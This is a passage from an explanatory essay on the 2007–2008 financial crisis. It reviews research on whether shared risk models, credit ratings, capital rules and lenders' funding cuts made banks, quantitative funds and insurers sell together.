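The systems that banks built to the common Basel specification differed in many ways. The five banks in O'Brien and Szerszen's study used between one and five years of past data. One adjusted historical simulation to make it more sensitive to recent volatility, and another simulated market moves from a fitted distribution. Of the six banks in Berkowitz and O'Brien's study, several calculated VaR separately for parts of the portfolio, such as currencies and interest rates, and added up the results. This overstates the total, since the parts rarely all have their largest losses on the same day. The three banks with the least modelling experience produced the most cautious figures.

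Even banks that used the same method got different results. Of the three that used standard historical simulation, two were among the better performers in the crisis and one was among the two that did very badly.

Comparisons between banks mix differences in method with differences in holdings. In *Model Risk of Risk Models*, Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014) isolated the effect of method by applying six common ways of calculating VaR to the same assets, the shares of US financial firms from 1970 to 2012. The methods included historical simulation, an exponentially weighted average and two kinds of GARCH model. For each day, they divided the highest of the six forecasts by the lowest, so the ratio would be 1 if all the methods agreed.

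The ratio of the highest to the lowest risk estimate averaged 2.26, so a bank could typically have more than halved its reported risk by switching from the most cautious method to the least cautious. The ratio peaked at 7.6 for a typical share and reached 71 for one share. No method always gave the highest or the lowest estimate. The estimates were mostly close in calm markets and much further apart in crises.

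This disagreement is compatible with the high correlations between banks' VaR figures in 2007–2008, because the ratio measures how far apart the forecasts are, while correlation measures whether they rise and fall together. One model may forecast twice the loss of another while both forecasts are rising, and rising forecasts push banks towards their limits. The disagreement therefore protects less against joint selling than a ratio of 2.26 might suggest. It would mainly affect how much each bank had to sell.

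The banks' VaR figures probably rose together because their models used long stretches of past data and adjusted slowly as the same turbulent market days entered that data. This was enough to produce the high correlations, even though the banks used different software.

### Did VaR or lenders make banks shrink?

Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, make the strongest case that VaR did govern what banks did in the crisis. They studied eight large US institutions, including Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns and JPMorgan Chase, and focused on leverage, the ratio of a bank's assets to its equity. The three quantities in their argument are linked by definition:

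VaR / equity = (VaR / assets) × (assets / equity)

A bank that keeps VaR at a constant share of its equity must halve its leverage when the risk of each dollar of assets doubles. Adrian and Shin found that banks behaved roughly this way. VaR per dollar of assets rose steeply in the crisis, while the ratio of VaR to equity hardly changed. Average leverage fell by more than five times its pre-crisis standard deviation between the second and fourth quarters of 2008. Adrian and Shin concluded that banks had managed their balance sheets to keep VaR in line with equity, and so had withdrawn credit when the system was under most stress.

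Their regressions for the five Wall Street investment banks fit the rule less closely. When VaR per dollar of assets was 10% higher, leverage was about 4% lower, compared with the roughly 9% implied by the rule. The rule fit the eight institutions better during the crisis.

The timing does not fit well with the idea that VaR caused the cuts in leverage. VaR per dollar of assets peaked in June 2009, about half a year after leverage fell steeply. Leverage rose slightly until Bear Stearns ran into trouble in March 2008, even though VaR at the banks in O'Brien and Szerszen's sample had been rising slowly since the previous summer. If VaR limits had determined when banks cut leverage, the cuts should have started earlier and been deepest in mid-2009.

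Lenders reacted faster. Adrian and Shin report that changes in leverage had a correlation of −0.33 with changes in VaR per dollar of assets and −0.52 with changes in credit default swap spreads, the price of insurance against the banks' default. The difference may be partly chance, but it is what one would expect if banks shrank because lenders had become afraid to lend to them.

Adrian and Shin's comparison also has an arithmetic problem, because assets appear in both ratios. Suppose lenders refuse to renew their loans to a bank, and the bank repays them by selling short-term government debt, which adds almost nothing to its VaR. Its assets fall while its VaR and equity stay the same. Leverage drops, VaR per dollar of assets rises, and the ratio of VaR to equity doesn't change. The bank appears to have followed the VaR rule exactly, even though it didn't consult a risk model.

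Adrian and Shin's own explanation is that lenders make a bank act as if it followed a VaR rule. In their model, the bank can buy good securities or riskier ones with a lower expected return. The riskier ones tempt the owners, who keep the gains if the gamble succeeds and leave much of the loss to the lenders if it fails. Lenders protect themselves by capping the bank's debt. Under fairly general assumptions about extreme losses, they lower the cap in bad times by just enough to keep the bank's probability of default constant, as a VaR rule would. Adrian and Shin say that other explanations are possible.

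Adrian and Shin (2007) found in *Liquidity and Leverage* that changes in securities dealers' repo borrowing forecast changes in the VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility. A repo is a short-term loan in which the borrower sells a security and agrees to buy it back. When this borrowing shrank, the VIX tended to rise. The result suggests that funding matters for market turbulence, but it doesn't show whether the dealers or their lenders chose to cut the borrowing.

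Lenders are the more likely cause of the sharp cuts in late 2008, though rising VaR may have added to them. Some lenders may have used VaR to set their margins, in which case a shared risk method would have contributed to the selling even if the banks that sold ignored their own VaR. Separating these causes would again require data on how close each bank was to its VaR limit.

### Italian banks and their limits

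Data on banks' internal VaR limits are rare, but the Bank of Italy collects them. In *Fuelling fire sales?* (2021), Leardi, who works at the Bank of Italy, used daily VaR figures and limits from April 2012 to December 2013 for banks that held more than half of the Italian banking system's trading portfolio. Leardi divided each bank's VaR by its limit, averaged the results and tested whether this average helped to predict the volatility of the Italian share index.

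When banks had used more of their limits, volatility tended to be higher the next day, even after Leardi allowed for past volatility and for the gap between Italian and German government bond yields. Limit use two days earlier had a negative effect of similar size on volatility, which Leardi interpreted as the market correcting an overreaction. Past volatility didn't help to predict how much of their limits the banks used.

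VaR is itself a forecast of risk, so it could predict volatility even if limits had no effect. Leardi checked this by dividing VaR by the size of the trading portfolio instead of by the limit, and the relationship disappeared. The check is useful but doesn't rule out another explanation. VaR can approach its limit because assets have become riskier or because the bank has bought more of them, and dividing by portfolio size removes the second effect along with the limit. The original result might therefore reflect banks that had built up large positions before volatile days, whether or not their limits restricted them.

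The effect was also small. By Leardi's estimates, if the average bank used another ten percentage points of its limit, annualised volatility would be about 0.16 percentage points higher the next day, when volatility over the period averaged almost 25%. The average bank was not close to its limit, using 51% of it over the period and 74% at the highest point. A few banks may have been much closer, which the average would not show. Leardi assumed that banks near their limits would sell, but the regressions include no data on whether they did.

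Leardi saw the result as support for the European Central Bank's decision in April 2020 to temporarily lower banks' capital requirements for market risk. The pandemic had made markets extremely volatile, and the ECB wanted banks to be able to go on trading. The decision changed the rule attached to the models but not the models themselves.

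## What trading records show about who sold and why

Bank records contain VaR figures and trading results but don't list sales. The evidence is better for two other groups of investors. The quantitative funds that lost heavily in August 2007 traded shares on public exchanges, which record the time and price of every trade. US insurers, many of which held mortgage securities, must report each purchase and sale.

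### The quantitative funds in August 2007

The funds kept their positions secret, so outsiders had to reconstruct them. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a fund with a very simple rule. Lo was a professor at MIT and chief scientist of a quantitative investment firm, and Khandani was a graduate student at MIT. Each day their simulated fund bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better:

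position in a share = −(its return yesterday − the average return yesterday) / number of shares

The long and short positions are equal in value, so the fund's returns don't depend on whether the market rises or falls. It earns money when share prices that have moved too far move back.

The strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated earned 0.57% a day on average in 1998 but only 0.13% in 2007, when far more money was pursuing similar strategies. To match its 1998 return, a fund in 2007 needed positions worth about nine times its capital, compared with twice its capital in 1998. With positions worth eight times its capital, as Khandani and Lo assumed, the simulated fund lost 4.6% on Tuesday 7 August, 11.3% on Wednesday and 11.4% on Thursday, then gained 23.7% on Friday. The S&P 500 rose on the first two of those days, so a falling market can't explain the losses. The press reported that several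 real funds had lost between 5% and 30% that month, which is consistent with the simulation.

In a second paper a year later, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) tried to identify the sellers. Each month, they ranked the shares in the S&P 1500 index by five measures that quantitative investors commonly use. Three compare a company's book value, earnings or cash flow with its share price, and a high ratio means that the share looks cheap. The other two measure momentum, which is recent growth in share price or earnings. For each measure, they simulated a portfolio that bought the top tenth of shares and sold short the bottom tenth.

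The three portfolios of cheap shares began to lose value at the start of July, a month before the crash. That alone proves little, because investors may simply have gone off cheap shares. But a fund that closes such a portfolio has to sell the top tenth and buy back the bottom tenth, so both should trade more than the shares in the middle. Khandani and Lo tested this with an equation for each day:

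turnover = a + d₁ × |rank₁ − 5.5| + … + d₅ × |rank₅ − 5.5| + error

Turnover is the fraction of a company's shares that changed hands, and each rank runs from 1 to 10. In early August, the five measures explained more than 10% of the differences in turnover between companies. They had never explained as much as 5% in the first half of the year.

Prices at five-minute intervals show that the first burst of selling ran from about 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August. The second began when the market opened on Monday 6 August, lasted until about 1 p.m. and was strongest in financial companies. Khandani and Lo used the movements of the five portfolios to infer what the sellers had owned. Both times the sellers had probably bet on shares that were cheap relative to book value and against those with fast-growing earnings. But on the other three measures, the inferred bets on 6 August were the reverse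 of those on 1 August. If the inference is right, the portfolios that started the trouble differed considerably.

### Why the losses grew and then reversed

Khandani and Lo also simulated a market-maker, a trader who buys what others are in a hurry to sell and hopes to resell it soon at a higher price. Every five minutes, the simulation bought the shares that had just fallen most, sold short those that had just risen most, and closed the positions five minutes later. This strategy normally made a profit, but it lost slightly on 6 and 7 August, when the sellers kept pushing prices in the same direction, and lost about fifteen times as much on 8 August.

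The turnover equation gives little sign that heavier selling caused the larger loss. Except for shares with strong or weak price momentum, the shares that quantitative funds favoured traded no more unusually on 8 and 9 August than earlier in the week. Khandani and Lo concluded that some buyers had left. By 2007 hedge funds did much of the market-making in US shares, and unlike the exchanges' official market-makers, they could stop at any time. The timing doesn't fully fit this explanation, because Khandani and Lo's direct estimate of price impact didn't jump until 10 August, two days after the supposed withdrawal, although it had already risen well above its early July level before the crash.

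An investor who followed the slower, daily version of the strategy on 8 August and held the positions for five days earned 8.2% without extra borrowing. By the close on Monday 13 August, all five portfolios were within 2% of their values on the morning of 8 August.

Many funds missed part of the recovery because they had already cut their positions. Suppose a fund with the simulated returns falls from 100 on Monday evening to 75 on Thursday evening. If it keeps its positions, Friday's rebound takes it back to about 93, but if it halves them on Thursday evening, it ends the week with about 84. For funds that sold, whether by choice or because their lenders made them, a mostly temporary market loss therefore became permanent.

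The rebound is good evidence that the selling had pushed prices down. If the funds had all discovered that their forecasts were wrong, we would not expect the shares to return to their earlier prices within days.

### Separate models, similar portfolios

Of the events in the crisis, August 2007 most closely resembles what people fear from AI. Each fund built its own trading model, but the funds studied the same historical data. Khandani and Lo argued that this would lead them to the same patterns: shares tend to do well if they are cheap, belong to small companies or have risen over the past six months. Models built separately could therefore recommend much the same portfolio. Financial firms could likewise train AI models separately, or buy them from different companies, and still end up with the same investments.

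Many managers also literally shared a model, because they measured risk and constructed portfolios with commercial software from the same few vendors, including MSCI/BARRA, Northfield and APT. Khandani and Lo thought this had almost certainly given the managers common exposures, but they had no data on which funds used which software. Comparing the losses of one vendor's customers with those of other funds would directly test the effect of sharing a model.

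The funds' risk models may also have shared a flaw. Rothman, an investment bank analyst whose notes from that month Khandani and Lo cite, concluded that most of these models had understated the danger because they did not reflect that quantitative funds had become an asset class of their own. Danielsson and Shin had criticised VaR models for much the same omission.

When funds hold the same shares, losses can spread between them whatever their reasons for choosing those shares. Khandani and Lo illustrate this with a deliberately absurd strategy that buys shares with odd identification numbers and sells short those with even ones. If several large funds follow it and one has to close its positions quickly, the others lose money. The strategy involves no forecast, so the overlap in the funds' positions is enough to spread the loss.

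Managers who cut their positions that week were probably going against their own trading models. After a day of heavy losses, the simulated fund's rule leads on average to larger positions of the same kind, because the shares it owns have fallen further behind the rest. A model that selects cheap shares would also rate them as cheaper. The portfolio insurers of 1987, by contrast, sold because their formula required it.

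A comparison with 1998 also suggests that shared research isn't enough to cause a crash. The simulated strategy comes from papers published in 1990, so it was already public when LTCM nearly failed. Yet it showed no sign of stress in August or September 1998. Khandani and Lo suggest three reasons, all of which they thought might be partly right: compared with 2007, fewer firms traded both bonds and shares, much less money followed these share strategies, and the funds borrowed much less.

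The evidence is weakest on what triggered the selling. Khandani and Lo favor the explanation that a bank's trading desk or a fund with several strategies had lost money on credit, perhaps faced a margin call, and raised cash by closing a large share portfolio. They inferred this from the speed of the price moves and the calm in the market as a whole. In their second paper, they allowed that several managers might instead have decided separately to borrow less, without knowing how many others held the same shares. They also withdrew their first paper's claim that some people in the industry knew what had happened, because even those involved may have known only part of it.

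The records are therefore strong, though indirect, evidence that funds held overlapping positions, and shared judgement is the most plausible reason. They don't show whether limits and lenders forced the sales or managers chose them. Either way, the first seller need not have made any of the same forecasts as the funds that lost money.

### Insurers and their mortgage securities

Researchers can see which insurers sold, when and at what price. In *Did Capital Requirements and Fair Value Accounting Spark Fire Sales*, Merrill, Nadauld and colleagues (2012) used reports from 385 US insurers on mortgage securities issued without government backing. For each of 5,014 insurer trades, they compared the price with that of an earlier recorded trade in the same security. They adjusted for changes in the default rate of the underlying mortgages and in local house prices.

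The study tests how two rules work together. US regulators intervene if an insurer's capital falls below twice a basic requirement, which depends on the risk of its assets. A bond rated A or higher adds 0.4% of its value to that requirement, a B-rated bond adds 10% and a CCC-rated bond adds 23%. Selling its safest bonds therefore does almost nothing to raise an insurer's ratio of capital to the requirement, even though those bonds are the easiest to sell.

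The second rule concerns accounting. Property and casualty insurers, which cover things like homes, cars and businesses, had to reduce the recorded value of a badly downgraded security to its market price. Before 2009, life insurers could usually keep it at its original cost. A life insurer that sold such a security at a low price therefore had to record the whole loss, while a property insurer had already recorded most of it.

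Merrill and colleagues give an example of an insurer with $120 million in bonds. Bonds worth $1 million fall from a top rating to CCC, and their market price drops to 60 cents on the dollar. The insurer could sell them in a hurry for 50 cents and buy top-rated bonds instead. The table's first column of figures gives Merrill and colleagues' results, and the other two apply the same arithmetic to a milder downgrade to B at the same prices.

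| Ratio of capital to requirement | CCC, at market price | B, at market price | B, at original cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the downgrade | 2.27 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| After the downgrade | 1.93 | 2.03 | 2.13 |
| After selling at 50 cents | 2.07 | 2.07 | 2.07 |

With the milder downgrade, selling improves the ratio of the insurer that values the bond at its market price and worsens the ratio of the insurer that values it at its original cost. Only the first insurer has a reason to sell, even though both own the same bond, see the same rating and face the same buyers.

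The trades fit this reasoning fairly well. Property insurers sold newly bought mortgage securities about five months sooner than life insurers did. Property insurers with below-average capital sold about six months sooner than other property insurers, but capital made no clear difference among life insurers before 2009.

Prices are harder to interpret, because an insurer may be short of capital because it bought bad securities. Merrill and colleagues therefore looked at insurers that were under pressure for another reason, which was that their insurance business had paid out more cash than it took in, for example because claims rose. Among the property insurers in this group, those with a substantially larger cash shortfall sold at prices 8% to 12% lower. Life insurers showed a similar pattern only from 2009, when their accounting rule changed. The discounts were largest on the securities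 with the most defaults, where selling reduces the capital requirement most.

An insurer short of cash might have to sell a bad security quickly and get a poor price whatever the capital rules. The difference between the two kinds of insurer is better evidence that the rules mattered, since life insurers short of cash sold at no special discount while their rule let them value securities at original cost. The 2009 rule change supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is limited because only 340 of the 5,014 trades took place that year, and some of those involved property insurers.

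These results concern the price of sales more than their number. In 2006, about 63% of the trades in the sample were sales. In 2008, the worst year of the crisis, only about 21% were, so most of the insurers' trades were purchases. That summer, they made fewer than 20 sales a month. The sample doesn't cover all their trades, and a count gives small and large trades the same weight. Still, the pattern looks more like a few insurers selling at low prices in a market with hardly any buyers than a rush to sell.

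In *Why were there fire sales of mortgage-backed securities by financial institutions*, Merrill, Nadauld and colleagues (2013) extended the data to 14,172 trades by 1,014 insurers, up to 2012, and estimated the discount at 10% to 12%. Prices partly recovered after the crisis, and recovered more when the previous seller had been short of capital. During the crisis, the prices of similar securities had also varied unusually widely, and the insurers that normally traded them most had pulled back. In the published version, *Were there Fire Sales in the RMBS Market?*, Merrill, Nadauld and colleagues (2021) still attribute the incentive to sell to the combination of capital rules and market-price accounting.

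This is the clearest evidence in the trading records of selling under shared limits. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the common model, here the credit rating. Every insurer's capital requirement depended on the ratings, so the data include no insurers without them to compare against. Insurers did differ in their spare capital and in the accounting rule they followed, and those differences explain much of who sold. Defaults on the underlying mortgages had also risen steeply, so any reasonable measure of risk would have raised the requirement.

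At the end of 2009, state regulators stopped using ratings to set insurers' capital requirements for these securities and instead used loss estimates from a single model by the asset manager PIMCO. Under the new rule, a security already written down close to its expected value needed little capital, even if its rating was poor. The whole industry now depended on one company's model, yet according to Merrill and colleagues, the change greatly weakened the effect of falling market prices on life insurers' capital requirements.

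### How accounting rules changed behaviour before the crisis

The market-price rule also influenced what insurers had bought. Ellul, Jotikasthira and colleagues (2013), in *Mark-to-Market Accounting and Systemic Risk*, studied 1,882 insurers from 2004 to 2007. As in the mortgage data, insurers were more likely to sell a security after a large fall in its price if they had to record it at that price. In the years before the crisis, property insurers also increased their holdings of asset-backed securities and low-rated bonds less than life insurers did, and were less inclined to pick the highest-yielding bonds within a rating. Ellul and colleagues argue that property insurers expected the rule to hurt them in a downturn and prepared for it.

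Life and property insurers run different businesses, which could explain the gap. So the study also compared insurers of the same type, using differences in how strictly US states enforced the use of market prices, and reached similar conclusions.

A limit that makes firms sell in a crisis can also make them hold less of the risky asset beforehand, and these two effects may roughly cancel out. Securities that property insurers held in unusually large amounts did not rise and fall more with the market than those that life insurers favoured. A theory that takes firms' positions as given would leave out the second effect.

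Original-cost accounting also caused some sales. Ellul and colleagues describe earlier work which found that life insurers using it kept their downgraded securities and sold corporate bonds that had risen in value, because this let them record a profit and improve their capital. The prices of those bonds fell even though the bonds had nothing to do with mortgages. The accounting rule therefore helped determine which assets insurers sold, as well as whether they sold.

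Laux and Leuz (2009), in *Did Fair-Value Accounting Contribute to the Financial Crisis?*, accepted that fire sales might have occurred in some markets but found little evidence that market-price accounting had caused them. If anything, they thought, banks had overvalued their assets. In a later review that Merrill and colleagues quote, Laux still saw no evidence that such accounting had caused "widespread fire sales of assets or contagion". Boyson, Helwege and Jindra pointed out that banks had many ways to improve their capital position without selling at a loss, and concluded that on balance banks had not held fire sales.

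The disagreement is partly about scale. The insurers' trades show that the rules could make a particular firm accept a lower price, but not that such sales caused much of the general fall in prices. Insurers made few sales in 2008, so theirs probably did not. Banks also held many of these securities, but no comparable record of their trades exists.

### Who sold and who bought in 2008

For the system as a whole, researchers have to rely on changes in each type of institution's holdings. *Balance Sheet Adjustments during the 2008 Crisis* (He, Khang and Krishnamurthy, 2010) estimates these changes for mortgage-backed and other asset-backed securities between the end of 2007 and early 2009. Hedge funds and securities dealers reduced their holdings by roughly $800 billion. Commercial banks increased theirs by roughly $550 billion, and government holdings also grew.

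Zhiguo He, In Gu Khang and Arvind Krishnamurthy attribute the pattern to differences in funding. Hedge funds and dealers had financed their securities with repo loans, which lenders could refuse to renew at a few days' notice. Commercial banks had steadier funding, such as insured deposits, and could borrow more while others had to repay. The banks' leverage rose sharply during the crisis.

A common risk model explains this division poorly. If rising VaR had been enough to make institutions sell, large commercial banks should have sold too, since their VaR was rising in the same months, but as a group they bought. Individual banks may still have sold under VaR limits, and those sales would not show up in the totals.

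The estimates also rely on national accounts, which don't separate the riskiest mortgage securities from those with government backing, so they can't show whether a commercial bank added safe securities while selling risky ones. Holdings change when loans mature, prices fall or one institution takes over another, so a change in holdings doesn't always reflect a trade. Even so, lost funding explains the broad movement of securities from dealers to banks better than a shared forecast or a shared VaR method does.

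### An index that assumes the selling

Duarte and Eisenbach (2021), in *Fire-Sale Spillovers and Systemic Risk*, measured how much damage fire sales could do to the US banking system. Their index starts with banks' actual balance sheets and works through a hypothetical shock:

1. Assets lose value, which raises each bank's leverage.
2. Banks sell assets to move back towards their earlier leverage.
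3. The sales lower prices, more so for assets that are hard to sell.
4. Every bank that holds those assets loses money.

The index is the loss from the last step as a share of the banks' initial equity. Suppose ten banks each have assets of 100 and equity of 10, and a shock costs them 1% of their assets. Each now has assets of 99 and equity of 9, and must sell 9 of assets to get back to assets of ten times equity. If selling 100 lowers the price by 1%, their combined sales of 90 lower it by another 0.9%. The banks lose about 8 on the 900 they still hold, or about 8% of their combined initial equity of 100.

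The real index began to rise quickly in 2004 and had tripled by 2008. Most of the increase came from illiquid assets becoming more concentrated and banks becoming quicker to cut their leverage. Banks were growing more exposed to one another's sales well before the crisis.

The index measures overlapping positions well but can't be used to test what part risk models played. Banks sell in the calculation because its second step assumes that they do. Ten banks with ten different risk models would produce the same 8% loss as ten banks sharing one, if they had the same balance sheets and followed the same leverage rule. The calculation would also treat a bank as a seller even if it believed prices would recover and had the money to wait.

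## How credit-rating models put one error into many portfolios

A VaR model gives each bank a figure for its own positions, while a credit rating gives every investor the same assessment of a security. Ratings are therefore closer to what people fear from a shared AI model, because one wrong rating can enter every portfolio that relies on it. Ratings of mortgage securities depended heavily on assumptions the agencies had to make about how often loans would default together.

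### How tranches made safe securities out of risky loans

If a bank pools mortgages and sells equal shares in the pool, each share is about as risky as the average mortgage. To create safer securities, the bank can instead divide the pool into tranches, which are claims with an order of priority. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only when the tranches below it have nothing left.

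Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain this with two bonds. Each bond pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and each has a 10% chance of default. The junior tranche pays $1 only if both bonds pay. The senior tranche pays $1 unless both default. If the defaults are independent, the chance that the senior tranche fails is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. If the bonds always default together, it is 10%, and the tranche is no safer than the bonds. In general,

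chance that the senior tranche fails = 0.01 + 0.09 × ρ

where ρ is the default correlation, which is 0 for independent bonds and 1 for bonds that always default together. A correlation of 0.2 gives 2.8%. Going by the ten-year default rates that the rating agency Fitch used at the time, a 10% chance of default corresponds to a rating of about BB, below what investors regard as safe. A 1% chance corresponds to AA, and 2.8% falls between A and BBB.

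Correlation changes who bears the losses on the pool, but not the average loss. As ρ rises from 0 to 1, the junior tranche's chance of failing falls from 19% to 10%, while the senior tranche's rises from 1% to 10%. Agencies had built their business on rating individual companies, which doesn't require an estimate of ρ. Rating mortgage tranches does, and the agencies had little to base that estimate on because large-scale subprime lending was recent.

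Larger pools can produce more safe securities. With three independent bonds, the three tranches fail with probabilities of 27.1%, 2.8% and 0.1%, so two of the three are safer than the bonds. Banks could also pool the riskier tranches of several deals and divide them again. Two junior tranches from separate pools, each with a 19% chance of failing, yield a new senior tranche with a 3.6% chance of failing. But that figure assumes that the two pools are independent. If the two junior tranches always fail together, the new tranche also has a 19% chance of failing.

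### How errors compound

Coval and colleagues simulated this second round on a more realistic scale. They created 40 CDOs, each holding 100 bonds with a 5% chance of default within five years and a default correlation of 0.2. In each CDO, the junior tranche took losses up to 6% of the pool, the middle tranche took losses from 6% to 12%, and the senior tranche took the rest. They then pooled the 40 middle tranches into a new CDO and divided it the same way. The table shows the ratings (without plus or minus signs) that the tranches would deserve if one assumption were wrong.

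| Tranche | As assumed | Correlation 0.4 instead of 0.2 | Default chance 7.5% instead of 5% | Default chance 10% instead of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First CDO, middle | BBB | BB | B | CCC |
| First CDO, senior | AAA | A | AAA | A |
| Second CDO, middle | AAA | B | BBB | below the scale |
| Second CDO, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |

If the bonds' chance of default were 7.5% instead of 5%, their own rating would barely change, but the middle tranche of the second CDO would fall from AAA to BBB. At 10%, that tranche would lose half its expected payoff. The senior tranche of the first CDO would lose only about 0.01% of its own, although its rating would still drop to A. Default risk differs so little between the top grades that a rating can fall a long way without much loss of money.

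Most mortgage CDOs resembled the second kind, because the securities they held were already tranches of mortgage pools. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) examined 534 CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007. On average, about 70% of their assets were securities backed by home loans, and another 19% were tranches of other CDOs. About three-quarters of the assets dated from 2005 and 2006. The simulation assumed that defaults in different pools were unrelated, so it probably understates how badly these CDOs could do when house prices fell across the country.

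Even if the ratings had been correct, firms that filled their portfolios with AAA tranches could still have lost money together. In a pool of many loans, individual misfortunes such as illness or divorce largely average out, so the pool's losses depend mainly on the state of the economy. Senior tranches therefore fail mainly in severe downturns, when other senior tranches are failing too. A rating measures how likely or how large a loss is, but not when it will come. Coval and colleagues argue that investors should have demanded much higher returns on these tranches than on corporate bonds with the same rating.

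### From the agencies to the banks

The three agencies used similar methods. Each offered software built on a version of the Gaussian copula, a way of simulating loans that tend to default together. The program draws a random number for each loan, with the correlation between numbers set by the user, and counts the loan as defaulting if its number is low enough. It repeats this thousands of times to calculate how often the pool loses 10%, 20% or 30% of its value.

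The agency then finds the loss that the pool should exceed only with a very small probability. For an AAA rating over seven years, Fitch used a probability of 0.08%. If that loss is 30% of the pool, up to 70% of the CDO can be rated AAA. This is much the same calculation as VaR, but it estimates much rarer losses, for which past data are scarcest.

The agencies' ratings agreed closely. Benmelech and Dlugosz compared ratings of about 30,000 securities held inside CDOs and found correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 between agencies. S&P and Fitch gave the same initial rating to 81% of the securities that both rated. Some of this agreement arose because banks designed CDOs to get particular ratings. Banks often made the sale of a CDO conditional on particular ratings from particular agencies, and they could run the agencies' software for free and change the deal until it passed. We therefore can't tell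 from the correlations how closely the agencies would have agreed on securities that weren't designed to meet their standards.

Rating-based capital rules gave banks a reason to hold highly rated tranches. *The Recourse Rule, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Financial Crisis* (Miller, 2017) traces the low US capital requirement for AAA and AA tranches to a rule that regulators adopted in November 2001. The rule cut that requirement by at least 60% and set the requirement for BB tranches ten times as high.

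After the rule change, large banks that securitised loans increased their holdings of highly rated tranches until the third quarter of 2007, when the average holding was approaching the size of these banks' capital. Smaller banks were subject to the same rule and saw the same ratings, but their holdings changed little on average, so the rule and the ratings can't be the whole explanation. Miller cites Erel, Nadauld and Stulz, who thought that banks active in securitisation might have kept some tranches to show buyers that they trusted their own products.

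### The downgrades

Moody's downgraded structured securities, which include mortgage securities and CDOs, 986 times in 2006, 8,109 times in 2007 and 36,880 times in roughly the first nine months of 2008. Of the 2008 downgrades, 11,327 were of AAA securities. The average downgrade that year was 5.6 notches (a fall from AAA to AA+ is one notch). In 2002, when Moody's downgraded almost a third of corporate bonds, the average downgrade was 1.8 notches. Of 30 AAA tranches in mortgage-related CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 fell to junk (below BBB).

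A downgrade raised the capital requirement of every institution that held the security under a rule based on its rating. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, calculate that US insurers' capital requirements for mortgage securities would have quadrupled between 2008 and 2009 if regulators had kept the old rule. The increase would have come when insurers were already losing money on the same securities and found it hard to raise new capital.

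There is strong evidence that rating agencies used similar methods and gave similar ratings, that many firms had large holdings of the rated securities, and that the downgrades came at the same time. The evidence that this then led firms to sell together is weaker, since insurers made few sales in 2008 and large commercial banks as a group were adding to their mortgage and other asset-backed securities.

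Losses also varied widely among firms that could all see the same ratings. By early 2009, financial institutions had written off about $520 billion, including $218 billion on CDOs backed by mortgage and other asset-backed securities. Benmelech and Dlugosz list CDO losses of $34.1 billion at Citigroup, $33.2 billion at the insurer AIG and $26.1 billion at Merrill Lynch, but only $1.3 billion at JPMorgan Chase.

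### Was the model at fault?

Agency staff could depart from the model's result. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) obtained data from one of the three agencies on 916 CDOs, including its model's result for each one. They found that the agency had often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its model had calculated.

In an earlier version with the same title, Griffin and Tang (2009) report that the model would have allowed an average of about 63% of a CDO to be rated AAA, but about 75% actually was. The difference favoured the issuer in 84% of cases and was largest where the model was strictest. For the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, the AAA share was 43% under the model and 69% in the agency's actual ratings. For the fifth with the highest results, at about 85%, there was essentially no difference. The adjustments therefore made CDOs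 look more alike than they did under the model.

Griffin and Tang found that the adjustments were not explained by factors that could justify overruling the model, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses. CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely, which suggests that the staff were not correcting the model's mistakes. The agency had also relaxed its own standard. Before April 2007, 91% of AAA tranches met only the default-rate standard for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its published standard, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average.

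One agency's judgement reached as many investors as its model did, so a committee that is lenient on deal after deal can produce a common error without any software. But a rough calculation suggests that following the model would also have left investors with very large losses. Miller cites an estimate that write-downs on CDOs averaged 65%. If a CDO with an AAA tranche of 75% loses 65% of its value, the junior tranches absorb the first 25 points and the AAA investors lose the other 40, or 53% of their money. With the 63% AAA tranche that the model allowed, they lose 28 out of 63, or 44%. The calculation is only a rough guide because the averages come from different sets of CDOs.

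Part of the problem was the models' assumptions. In an investor's account quoted by Coval and colleagues, Fitch's staff said on a March 2007 call that their model for subprime securities assumed house prices would keep rising by a few percent a year. They said the model would break down completely if prices instead fell by 1% to 2% a year for an extended period, and that the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches. In *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing*, Luo, Tang and Wang (2009) used simulations to show that the wrong kind of model and a short data history could explain part of the mispricing of CDOs, so an honest analyst using the standard software could have made much of the same mistake.

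### Choosing among the agencies

Issuers paid for ratings and could show a deal to several agencies, then use the most favourable rating, a practice known as rating shopping. If this was common, differences between the agencies' models would have done little to protect investors, because issuers would have picked the agency whose model rated their deal highest.

Benmelech and Dlugosz found some evidence that issuers shopped for the agency that would give the best rating. After they controlled for the type of security and when it was issued, securities rated by only one agency were about 6 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those rated by three. Among securities with a single rating, those rated by S&P did worst. For CDOs backed by corporate debt, S&P's model had assumed that defaults in different industries were uncorrelated, which let issuers obtain the same rating with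 less protection against losses.

However, only about 6% of the securities had a single rating, so this simple form of shopping can't account for most of the downgrades. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found the opposite pattern among CDO tranches themselves, with AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulting more often than those rated by only one. This fits better with catering, in which agencies relax their standards to keep an issuer's business. By 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured securities, more than from its traditional business of rating corporate bonds.

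Under shopping, the models still differ but investors mostly see the lenient results, whereas under catering, competition makes the ratings themselves more alike. In both cases, a second rating gave investors less information than an independent opinion would have.

### Firms that did their own valuations

The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) suggests that a common rating wasn't enough to mislead everyone, because the large banks didn't all make much the same mistake. Supervisors from France, Germany, Switzerland, the UK and the US questioned eleven large banks and securities firms about their experience up to the end of 2007.

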